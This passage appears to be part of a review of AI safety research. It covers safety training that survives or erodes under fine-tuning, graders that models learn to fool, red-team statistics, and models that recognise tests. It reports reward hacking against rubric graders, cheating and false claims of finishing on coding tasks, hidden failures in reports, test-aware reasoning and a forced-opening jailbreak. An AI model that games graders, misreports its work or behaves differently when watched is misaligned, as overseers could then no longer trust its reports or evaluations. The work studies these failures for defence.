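The evaluations also differ in how closely they resemble the training. The seven trait tests use the same kinds of scenario and rubric as the training. HealthBench also scores conversations with rubrics, although physicians wrote them. Tests of factual accuracy, deception and compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models look more distant, but their scores tend to rise and fall with the trait score across OpenAI's models. Impossible coding tasks are further from the training in subject and format. OpenAI says the evaluations use different graders but does not identify the one that scored the training conversations, so it is unclear which evaluations, if any, use the same grader.

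Real conversations offer a further check, because a model is less likely to recognise them as tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. The gain on the other 37, calculated from the overall average, was about 11.5 points. Some of this difference may arise because ordinary conversations leave less room for improvement.

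### Hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning

The researchers also tested whether a prompt or a little further training could undo the good conduct. They first told both models to play a bad medical adviser who is overconfident and leaves out important facts. On five health and mental-health evaluations, the control's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Instructions to play a careful adviser improved both models by about the same amount. The trait model was therefore harder to steer towards harm than the control, but not generally less responsive to instructions.

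Next, they fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The figures show how far each score fell:

| Evaluation | Model before RL | Trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about values and aims | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait model still learned to give worse medical advice, but much less of the misconduct spread to other subjects. This could be useful to a developer who can't check every training task, since misconduct learned from one faulty task would do less damage elsewhere. However, the comparison model had received no RL, and OpenAI acknowledges that ordinary RL might make a model equally resistant. Fine-tuning the control in the same way would have tested this.

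### When later training contains no safety data

OpenAI's trait data stayed in the mix until the end of RL, so its main results do not show how long the improvement would last if training continued without that data. Later training is often harmless and unrelated to safety. Qi (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that even fine-tuning on common, benign datasets could weaken a model's safe behaviour, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

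The same can happen when developers turn a chat model into an agent. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on demonstrations of harmless web or coding tasks, then tested them on both harmless and harmful ones. These are some of the results before and after fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
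|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Part of the increase in completed harmful tasks reflects greater skill. Qwen, for example, completed more harmful web tasks even though it also refused more of them. Llama's coding results are the clearest evidence of weaker safety, because its success on harmless tasks did not change while its refusals nearly disappeared.

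Refusal may be easy to lose because so much of it depends on the first few words. All of Llama's refusals of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning on demonstrations that went straight to work, the model gave high probabilities to openings that start a task. When Hahm and colleagues forced it to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task again, so fine-tuning had not erased the ability. (It also completed fewer than half as many harmless web tasks as before.)

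*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from experiments on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that an agent could handle carelessly. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and changed the medical record, but after safety training it asked for the new dose.

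Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters first for safety and then for helpfulness. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse attempts without a separate reward model. To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut compared the final safety score with the scores of models trained for only one of the two aims:

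$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

For example, if the score is 1.4 after helpfulness training only, 2.4 after safety training only and 2.24 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, persistence is 0.84, or 84%. The measured average was also 84%, on benchmark tasks that were not in the training data. When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

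The helpfulness training may have been ineffective, an explanation Plaut doubts but could not rule out. The models also never learned to be both safe and helpful. Across all training runs, safety gains correlated with losses in helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$), even when training rewarded both at once. Yet the training data included strategies that scored well on both, such as looking up missing information before acting.

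These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in several ways. Plaut's safety training used the same kind of task as the later helpfulness training, whereas Hahm and colleagues relied on the safety training the models already had from their developers. The conduct also differed, since asking for a missing dose is compatible with being helpful, but demonstrations in which the model always complies work directly against refusal.

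The training method probably matters too. Hahm and colleagues trained their models to imitate demonstrations. Plaut used DPO, which compares attempts and penalises drift from the model at the start of each stage. In the second stage, that was the safety-trained model. Plaut argues that this penalty can't explain why the safety training persisted, because the first stage had the same penalty and changed the models much more.

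The effect of the update's size is harder to assess. Plaut trained only a small set of added parameters, which limits how the model can change. Quadrupling the rank of this adjustment gave roughly the same results, and average persistence was 84% at both strengths of the drift penalty, but neither comparison shows what a much larger update would do.

A better experiment would fine-tune copies of one safety-trained agent on the same harmless tasks, with safety data making up either 5% of the training mix or none of it, using both imitation and DPO. It would compare the copies after their parameters had changed by the same amount. If conduct deteriorates only without the safety data, keeping a small share in every later stage would be a precaution that adds little training.

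### Teaching a safe character with fewer refusals

OpenAI's idea of rewarding traits has some independent support from a different method. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach models the character of an honest, kind and principled person. A larger model played this role as it answered questions from personality and values surveys, then everyday scenarios that brought out the same traits. For example, a question about making friends easily became one about attending a neighbour's gathering. These answers formed most of the training data, which also included 240 refusals of harmful requests.

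The comparison model trained on almost exactly as much text, including refusals of the same 240 requests, but the rest was ordinary conversation. Pang and colleagues tested both on AdvBench, whose harmful requests did not overlap with the training data. They also tried an attack that forces the answer to begin with "Sure! Here is the answer you requested:", which gets round a refusal that depends on the opening words. To measure needless refusals, they used harmless requests that sound dangerous. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second for safe-role training, in per cent:

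| Model | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, forced opening | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3 / 0.8 | 41.3 / 19.6 | 24.0 / 35.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 16.7 / 2.3 | 65.1 / 23.3 | 24.4 / 42.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 5.2 / 0.6 | 42.6 / 16.5 | 30.0 / 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.8 / 0.0 | 17.2 / 28.6 | 26.4 / 42.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.0 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 1.9 | 56.8 / 66.4 |

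For the first three models, which had received only pretraining, safe-role training worked better on all three measures. The advantage under the forced opening suggests that the models had learned more than a standard way to start a refusal. Safe-role training also generally protected better than ordinary fine-tuning against types of harmful request that Pang and colleagues had kept out of training.

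The results were less consistent for the two models that already had safety training. Under the forced opening, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave harmful answers 28.6% of the time after safe-role training, compared with 22.5% before any further training. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning protected better against standard jailbreaks than safe-role training did. These two cases are more relevant because a developer would normally apply such a method to a model with some safety training.

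Needless refusal also remained a serious problem. Even the best of the three pretrained models fully answered only 54% of the harmless requests. Varying the training data with the everyday scenarios raised the share of harmless requests that the safe-role version of Gemma fully answered from 9.6% to 42.0%. Its average rate of harmful answers, without the forced opening, rose only from 0.7% to 1.8%.

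## Using graders trained on checkable tasks for tasks people cannot check

To reward good conduct, a developer must be able to recognise it, which is hard when the failure is something left out of a research report. One option is to train a grader on work that people can judge, then use it on work that they can't.

In the running example, this would take four steps:

1. People compare coding summaries with test logs and label each summary honest or misleading.
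2. A grader learns to predict these labels. Researchers call a grader of this kind a reward model.
3. The grader scores research reports, which nobody has labelled.
4. RL trains the model on those scores.

Trained graders are attractive because they make human judgements reusable. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that automatic scoring alone doesn't achieve this. If a program compares each answer with one that a person supplied, a person must still supply an answer for every new task.

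The grader's judgement has to carry over from summaries to reports, and the model also has to behave the same way in ordinary use as it does when the grader scores its reports. Even if the grader judged reports perfectly, the model could still behave differently when writing reports that are not graded.

### What a grader's misses cost

Suppose that 10% of reports hide a failed experiment and that the grader accepts every sound report. If it catches a share $c$ of the flawed ones, the flawed share of the reports it accepts is

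$$\frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-c)}$$

If a grader catches 95% of flaws, about 0.6% of the reports it accepts are flawed. If it catches 95% of flaws in coding summaries but only 60% in research reports, about 4.3% of the research reports it accepts are flawed, more than seven times the rate.

That calculation describes a model that has not yet been trained against the grader. Training changes which flaws the model produces. On a harder project, 20 of every 100 attempts might be sound, 60 might have a flaw the grader catches, and 20 might have a flaw it misses. The grader rewards the first and last groups equally. If training makes both more common by the same factor and eliminates all other attempts, half of the attempts will be sound and half will have a flaw the grader misses.

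The share of flawed attempts has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the share with flaws that the grader misses has risen from 20% to 50%. The grader used to catch three-quarters of flawed attempts and now catches none. Its acceptance rate has risen from 40% to 100%, so the training looks like a complete success. The outcome would be worse if the missed flaw scored higher than honest work, as a suspiciously tidy result might. Models learn similar shortcuts from faulty tests, but here the weakness is in the grader's judgement.

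### Early tests of grader transfer

Researchers cannot measure how well a grader performs on tasks that people cannot judge, but they can measure how well it performs after other large changes of task. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) introduced 69 such changes, or distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training the grader and a different one for testing it. The grader, based on LLaMA-30B, had to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better, so guessing would score 50%.

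Graders transferred well between some tasks. A grader trained on Python programming scored 84% on questions about American history, and one trained on easy visual puzzles scored 75% on much harder ones. Graders did much worse on tests that probed for particular mistakes. In a simplified version of one such test, the instruction asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. In tests of this kind, graders trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer that disobeyed the instruction.

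Clymer and colleagues suggest that the grader had learned to favour responses typical of people on the internet, which are usually good answers too. It chose the correct response 66% of the time on average, but it agreed 70% of the time with a cruder rule that picks whichever response is more predictable to the original model.

The researchers then selected 15 varied shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly and tried seven techniques on them. The best technique was to find a direction in the model's internal activations that separated good responses from bad ones, but it still scored close to or below chance on 6 of the 15. Because the researchers chose these shifts for their difficulty, 6 in 15 is not a typical failure rate. More worryingly, larger models, up to 30 billion parameters, did no better on average on the probing shifts, though they improved on the others. These models are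 small by current standards, so the trend may not have continued.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Two studies from 2024 gave more encouraging results by changing only the difficulty of the task. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models to answer questions, not to grade answers. They compared three scores on hard questions: with no training examples, with easy ones and with hard ones. The "supervision gap recovered" is

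$$\frac{S_{\text{easy}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{hard}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

If a model scores 50 with no examples, 58 with easy ones and 60 with hard ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones. With Llama-2-70b, the measured figure was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the examples were much easier. On college science questions, US eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

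In one test, easy examples gave better results on hard questions than hard examples did when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Hase and colleagues think that the examples mostly draw out knowledge from pretraining, which is also a common explanation for why skills transfer under RL. However, they could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

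In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained graders on competition mathematics problems from the first three of five difficulty levels, then applied them to the other two. The graders learned to judge each step of a solution, since a hard problem may consist of steps that also occur in easy ones.

When a model proposed many solutions and the grader weighted the vote among them, the grader helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. It helped less as a source of reward. These are the results for a model of 7 billion parameters, in per cent of problems solved:

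| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| RL on easy problems, rewarded for correct final answers | 42.0 | 14.1 |
| RL on all problems, with step-by-step scores from the grader | 45.4 | 14.9 |

Most of the gain on hard problems came without any grading of hard problems. The last row adds 0.8 points, about two problems in this test. The paper's best overall score for RL, 34.0%, came from training on better examples and includes the easy problems. On hard problems alone, the corresponding score was 16.0%, up from 14.9% before RL.

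In both studies, the labels on the easy tasks were mostly reliable. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had studied unreliable labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used small models to label data for much larger ones, to simulate people supervising a model more capable than themselves. Their measure resembles that of Hase and colleagues, but its baseline is the weak supervisor's own score. If the supervisor scores 60, and the strong model scores 75 when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90 when trained on correct labels, then the strong model has recovered half of the gap between 60 and 90.

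On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Changing the training loss to encourage the strong model to trust its own confident predictions raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the two models differed most in size. On reward modelling, where the strong model had to learn which responses people prefer, it usually recovered only about 10%. This is the task closest to training a grader, and Burns and colleagues did not use the resulting graders in RL.

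The strong models also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, though larger ones copied fewer. Burns and colleagues warn that this copying may be harder to avoid in future, because a very capable model will have a lot of information about how people judge things and could learn to predict a person's verdict, including any mistakes. Today's models were also pretrained on plenty of human-level work, so drawing out their ability may be unusually easy.

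### What later studies changed

Later work suggests that transfer across difficulty is less dependable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels based on how models performed on them. Transfer was limited, and it weakened as the gap between training and test difficulty widened, whether the test questions were easier or harder. Hase and colleagues saw a similar decline with third-grade questions, but in this study it was the norm. In a theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective, and advises against training the strong model on weak labels for too long.

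Changing a task's form can hurt transfer more than changing its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on short procedures, such as planning, and they mostly improved on longer ones in the same representation. Transfer to a different representation was almost zero or negative without a two-stage training sequence designed for it. A coding summary and a research report differ in form as well as difficulty, so the favourable results from 2024 may be weak evidence of how well a grader would transfer from one to the other.

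Many developers now also use rubrics like those in OpenAI's trait training to grade work that has no single correct answer. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. A rubric specifies more explicitly what the grader should check, but it can also give the model a clearer target to exploit.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how training affects what a grader misses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies, which were not used in training, checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many times all three checkers rejected the credit a response had newly earned for a criterion.

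| Measure | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Medical: new credits that were wrong | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science: criteria wrongly credited before training | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Science: new credits that were wrong | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The "before training" rows show errors among all criteria and the others show errors among new credits only, so they aren't directly comparable. The important result is the rise within the weak grader's runs, which matches the worked example, where training makes missed flaws more common. Larger Qwen models (14 and 32 billion parameters) showed the same rise in the medical runs. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked early and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the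 strong grader kept improving.

The graders made much the same kinds of mistakes throughout training. Both gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or covered the right topic without making the required point. The weak grader made these mistakes about seven times as often.

A better grader can't penalise what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain and under 9% to errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is a plausible cause of these flaws, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not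 test it by changing the weights. They also ran each configuration only once, and their checkers are language models that may miss the same problems as the graders.

Research reports would probably have the same problem. A rubric can require a limitations section, but a model can fill it with harmless limitations. The person writing the rubric can't ask for the failed experiments without knowing which ones they were.

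### Attempts to make graders harder to fool

Some remedies are meant to make the grader less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on one template that satisfies them all. This could discourage padding, but it can't penalise a flaw that none of the criteria cover. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to a grader so that researchers can study when a model learns to exploit them and whether an automated detector detects the exploitation. The exploits it lists for rubric graders include flattery, self-praise and length.

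*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes criteria that a program can check and shows the grader only the material it needs for each criterion. Limiting the material removes some opportunities to mislead the grader, but the grader needs to see more than the report to catch omissions.

Another approach is to help the judge during grading through debate, in which two models argue for competing answers and a weaker model decides between them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the rewards from debate with those from a judge that sees only the answer or gets advice from only one model. It finds that debate helps, but earlier work it cites found that debate and three other oversight games became less reliable as the supervised model grew stronger.

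Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become when they remove the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the signal correlated closely with the checkers' scores (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak grader, it stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward was still rising. The signal can't reveal a bad rubric, though. In the runs with the strong grader, the gap continued to narrow even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

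### Do these results apply to honesty?

Most of these studies measure whether answers are correct or high-quality, but a developer who wants honest reports needs evidence about honesty. One reasonable argument is that honesty should transfer more easily. If a model already represents what it has left out, as the Redwood researcher's observations suggest, training only has to get it to report it. Hase and colleagues also speculate that easy examples work by activating a general representation of truth, which would not depend on how hard the question is.

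But a task can be hard to check without being hard to solve. A sufficiently skilled grader can find the mistake in a long mathematical proof because everything it needs is in the proof. The evidence that a report omits something is in the experiment files, and more skill won't help a grader that doesn't read them. None of the easy-to-hard studies varied where the evidence was.

The models' incentives also differ, because a model trained against a grader earns reward for convincing mistakes, while nothing in the training used by Hase and colleagues rewarded making a wrong answer look right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, under this pressure, the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Very hard tasks can make this worse, because an honest attempt may produce no usable result. Bowkis and colleagues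 cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

Their paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, concerns AI agents that would take over research on making later AI systems safe. It distinguishes the true task from a training proxy, which is a related task that is easier to supervise. For example, a developer might want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, but train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, correctly predicting their results is also a poor guide to whether a model is honest. The developer can't discover this by measuring how well the training transfers to the true task, because that would require a way to judge the agent's work on that task.

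If nobody can judge the true task, researchers can only measure a stand-in with known answers, so it is unfair to fault the earlier experiments for using one. Clymer and colleagues proposed their wind tunnel for this reason. But hard mathematics may still be a poor stand-in for honest reporting, and researchers can choose one that shares more of the features that make the true task difficult.

### What would make a stand-in convincing

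Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of stand-ins for tasks people can't check. The first is work that experts can judge but non-experts can't, where non-experts would supply the labels and experts would measure the result. The second is research completed after the model's pretraining data ends, so that the answer is known but the model can't have memorised it. Using such research would also remove the doubt about leaked test questions in the study by Hase and colleagues. Either source could still measure only whether the model's conclusions are correct, so a study of honesty would also have to score what the model discloses.

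In the running example, the developer could set up research projects in an environment that records every experiment. The records would show which failures each report left out, but neither the grader nor the people who label its training data would see these records. The grader would learn from coding summaries, then read the ordinary project files and score the research reports, and the model would train on those scores. This last step is essential because a grader that does well on a fixed set of reports may do badly once a model has learned what the grader misses. Clymer and colleagues similarly note that a grader used for training has to perform well in the worst case, not just on average.

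The developer would also need to compare the trained model with the model before this training and with a copy rewarded using the complete records. In an invented example, disclosure is 40% before training, 70% after training with the grader, and 90% after training with the complete records. Training with the grader therefore achieved 60% of the improvement that the complete records made possible. If disclosure instead falls to 30% while the grader's scores rise, the model has learned to hide failures from the grader.

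A single result would apply only to projects like those in the experiment. The developer could repeat the experiment with longer projects, more scattered files and less familiar kinds of research, since the reports nobody can check differ from the stand-in in these ways. If the recovered share drops as each difference grows, the developer should expect it to be even lower on those reports. A share that stays level over a wide range would be a much better reason to use the grader on those reports than a high score on difficult mathematics.

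## What test results on some tasks establish about the others

Suppose the developer in the running example checks 3,000 coding summaries, drawn at random from real coding work, and finds no hidden failures. The model may still hide them occasionally. If it did so in 0.1% of summaries, a sample of 3,000 would come back clean about 5% of the time, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the upper limit $p$ comes from

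$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This limit applies only to the kinds of coding work in the sample, in the proportions in which the sample contains them.

### What a clean test is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how rare the failure is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass them all 59% of the time, so a clean result is only weak evidence against the lower rate.

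The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but test prompts are often written in families from a single template. If results within each family of $m$ prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, a standard correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 3,000 trials made up of 25 prompts from each of 120 templates, a correlation of only 0.1 would leave the equivalent of about 880 independent trials and raise the limit from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur adds that if an expert sends a model a hundred probes, each based on the previous reply, they count as only one trial.

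A clean result is also weak evidence of safety if an unsafe model would have been about as likely to produce one. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a testing procedure exposes 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the procedure instead flags 85% of acceptable models, a clean result divides those odds by only 1.5. To estimate how often the procedure exposes unsafe models, the developer needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault.

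### When part of the use goes untested

Suppose coding makes up 90% of the model's use and research reports, which nobody has tested, the other 10%. The overall failure rate is

$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{coding}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{reports}}$$

The coding test limits the first rate to 0.1% but doesn't limit the second, which could be as high as 100%. The overall rate could therefore be as high as $0.09\% + 10\%$, or about 10.1%. The coding test alone can't rule out that the model hides a failure in every report, though nobody would expect it to.

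More coding tests hardly help, whereas even a few checks of reports make a large difference. The table assumes that every check comes back clean and that the checkers miss nothing:

| Sample | Limit for coding | Limit for reports | Limit overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 summaries | 0.1% | 100% | 10.1% |
| 30,000 summaries | 0.01% | 100% | 10.0% |
| 3,000 summaries, 30 reports | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
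| 3,000 summaries, 100 reports | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| 3,000 summaries, 300 reports | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

(Each separate limit has 95% confidence, so the developer can be at least 90% confident that both hold.)

### Assuming that the situations overlap

Without checking any reports, the developer can narrow the gap only by assuming something about how the two kinds of task are related. One possible assumption is that no situation is more than $c$ times as common in the untested tasks as in the tests. Let $f(x)$ be the model's chance of failing in situation $x$. If that chance is the same wherever the situation occurs, then

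$$r_{\text{new}} = \sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x)\, f(x) \;\le\; c \sum_x P_{\text{test}}(x)\, f(x) = c\, r_{\text{test}}$$

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) proves a result of this kind for learned classifiers. If $c = 50$ and the tested rate is at most 0.1%, the untested rate is at most 5%, and the overall rate in the example is at most about 0.6%.

Justifying the figure of 50 is the hard part. If projects with evidence scattered over more than a hundred files make up 2% of the tests and all of the untested work, $c$ is already at least 50. If such projects never occur in the tests but do occur in the untested work, no finite $c$ exists, so there is no bound.

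Long tasks make this worse, because a situation then includes everything that has happened so far. Suppose each step of a particular course of events is 1.1 times as likely in research as in the tests. After 100 steps, that course of events is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, times as likely. A rate of 0.1% in the tests then puts no useful limit on the rate in research, even though no single step was much more likely there.

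Existing tests give little reason to think $c$ is small. Kaur compared the wording of prompts from two benchmarks of harmful requests with that of about 9,000 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might be much closer to what attackers write. Similarity in wording also doesn't provide an estimate of $c$.

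### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that does not require a limit on how much more common any situation becomes. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a particular experiment is a failure that the model must disclose. Let $h$ be the rule the model uses to decide. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, the bound is

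$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of wrong decisions on the new tasks, called the target.
- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of wrong decisions on the tested tasks, called the source.
- $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T)$ measures how different the inputs are. Take any two rules from $\mathcal{H}$, the set of rules under consideration, and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest such difference, so it lies between 0 and 2.
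- $\lambda$ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve.

If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 20% and $\lambda$ is 2%, the error on the new tasks is at most 27%.

The developer can estimate the divergence without knowing any right answers, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. For a language model, the divergence is likely to be too large for the bound to be useful, because coding summaries and research reports are easy to tell apart. If $\mathcal{H}$ is rich enough to include a rule that separates them perfectly, half the divergence can reach 1, and the bound then guarantees only that the error is at most 100%.

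The last term, $\lambda$, is the only one the developer can't measure without labels from the new tasks. Suppose half the experiments in both coding and research end with an error message. In coding, the message means that the experiment failed. In this research project, the experiments test whether a safeguard halts a program, so the message means success and its absence means failure. A model that discloses only the experiments with error messages makes no mistakes in coding but is wrong about every experiment in the project. The inputs look the same in both tasks, so the divergence is zero. $\lambda$ therefore accounts for all of the error on the project. It is 1 here because the error rates on the two tasks add up to 1 for any rule that uses only the message.

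*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says that measuring $\lambda$ usually takes at least some labelled target data. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) says that $\lambda$ is usually intractable to compute, and offers a bound that replaces it with the distance between the correct rules for the two domains. The developer can't measure that distance without knowing the correct rule for research reports. If the developer had enough labelled reports to estimate $\lambda$ well, they could measure the model's error on those reports directly. The bound is therefore more useful for listing what has to go right for behaviour to transfer than for calculating the risk.

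### Do scores on different evaluations go together?

If models that behaved well on one test usually behaved well on others, a developer could learn something about untested tasks without any of these assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* examines this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations, including ones for deception, reward hacking, sycophancy and health advice. It ranks the models on each evaluation and measures how well each pair of rankings agrees, using Spearman's correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation).

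The average correlation between evaluations was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, the average stayed between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of the shuffles, so the evaluations have something in common, but not much. Combining evaluations gave better predictions. The researchers used a summary score from 32 evaluations to predict the ranking on the remaining one, and repeated this for each evaluation. The average correlation between prediction and result was 0.288, or 0.165 after they removed the influence of general capability.

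Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in rankings that one measure accounts for. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.107 accounts for about 1%.

Some pairs of tests correlate much more strongly than average. The score for beneficial traits correlated at 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy. But EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks did not correlate strongly, although both nominally measure reward hacking. With only 13 models, a correlation must reach roughly 0.56 to be significant by the usual test, and some of the 528 pairs will reach that by chance. The models also come from one company and share much of their training, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

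Even a high correlation across models between scores on two tasks would not show that training on one improves the other. Suppose a company adds separate training for honest coding and honest medical advice to every new release. Both scores rise with each release and correlate almost perfectly, although neither kind of training affects the other task. If the company then drops the medical training, the coding score will not reflect the change. OpenAI's health-only run is much better evidence of transfer because it had a control.

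### Tests that the model has trained on or can recognise

Training on scenarios like those in a test can spoil the test, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail. A developer can also spoil a test gradually by repeatedly adjusting the training data and keeping whichever version scores best. The sampling formula no longer applies to the final score, because that version was chosen for doing well on the test. Kaur therefore recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets under controlled access.

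A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. Their collection included the scheming tests that Apollo Research and OpenAI introduced in September 2025, along with tests of reward hacking, coding and mathematics. They compared GPT-5.2's behaviour on these tests with its behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations:

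| Measure | Tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judges the transcript to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen (alignment tests only) | 62–76% | 0.12% |
| The model states in its reasoning that it is in an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |

The first row shows what the model can work out when asked. The copy that was asked mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, and the model doing the task may not have considered them. The other two rows are more worrying because nobody had asked the model. A monitor also judged that such reasoning influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed real conversations.

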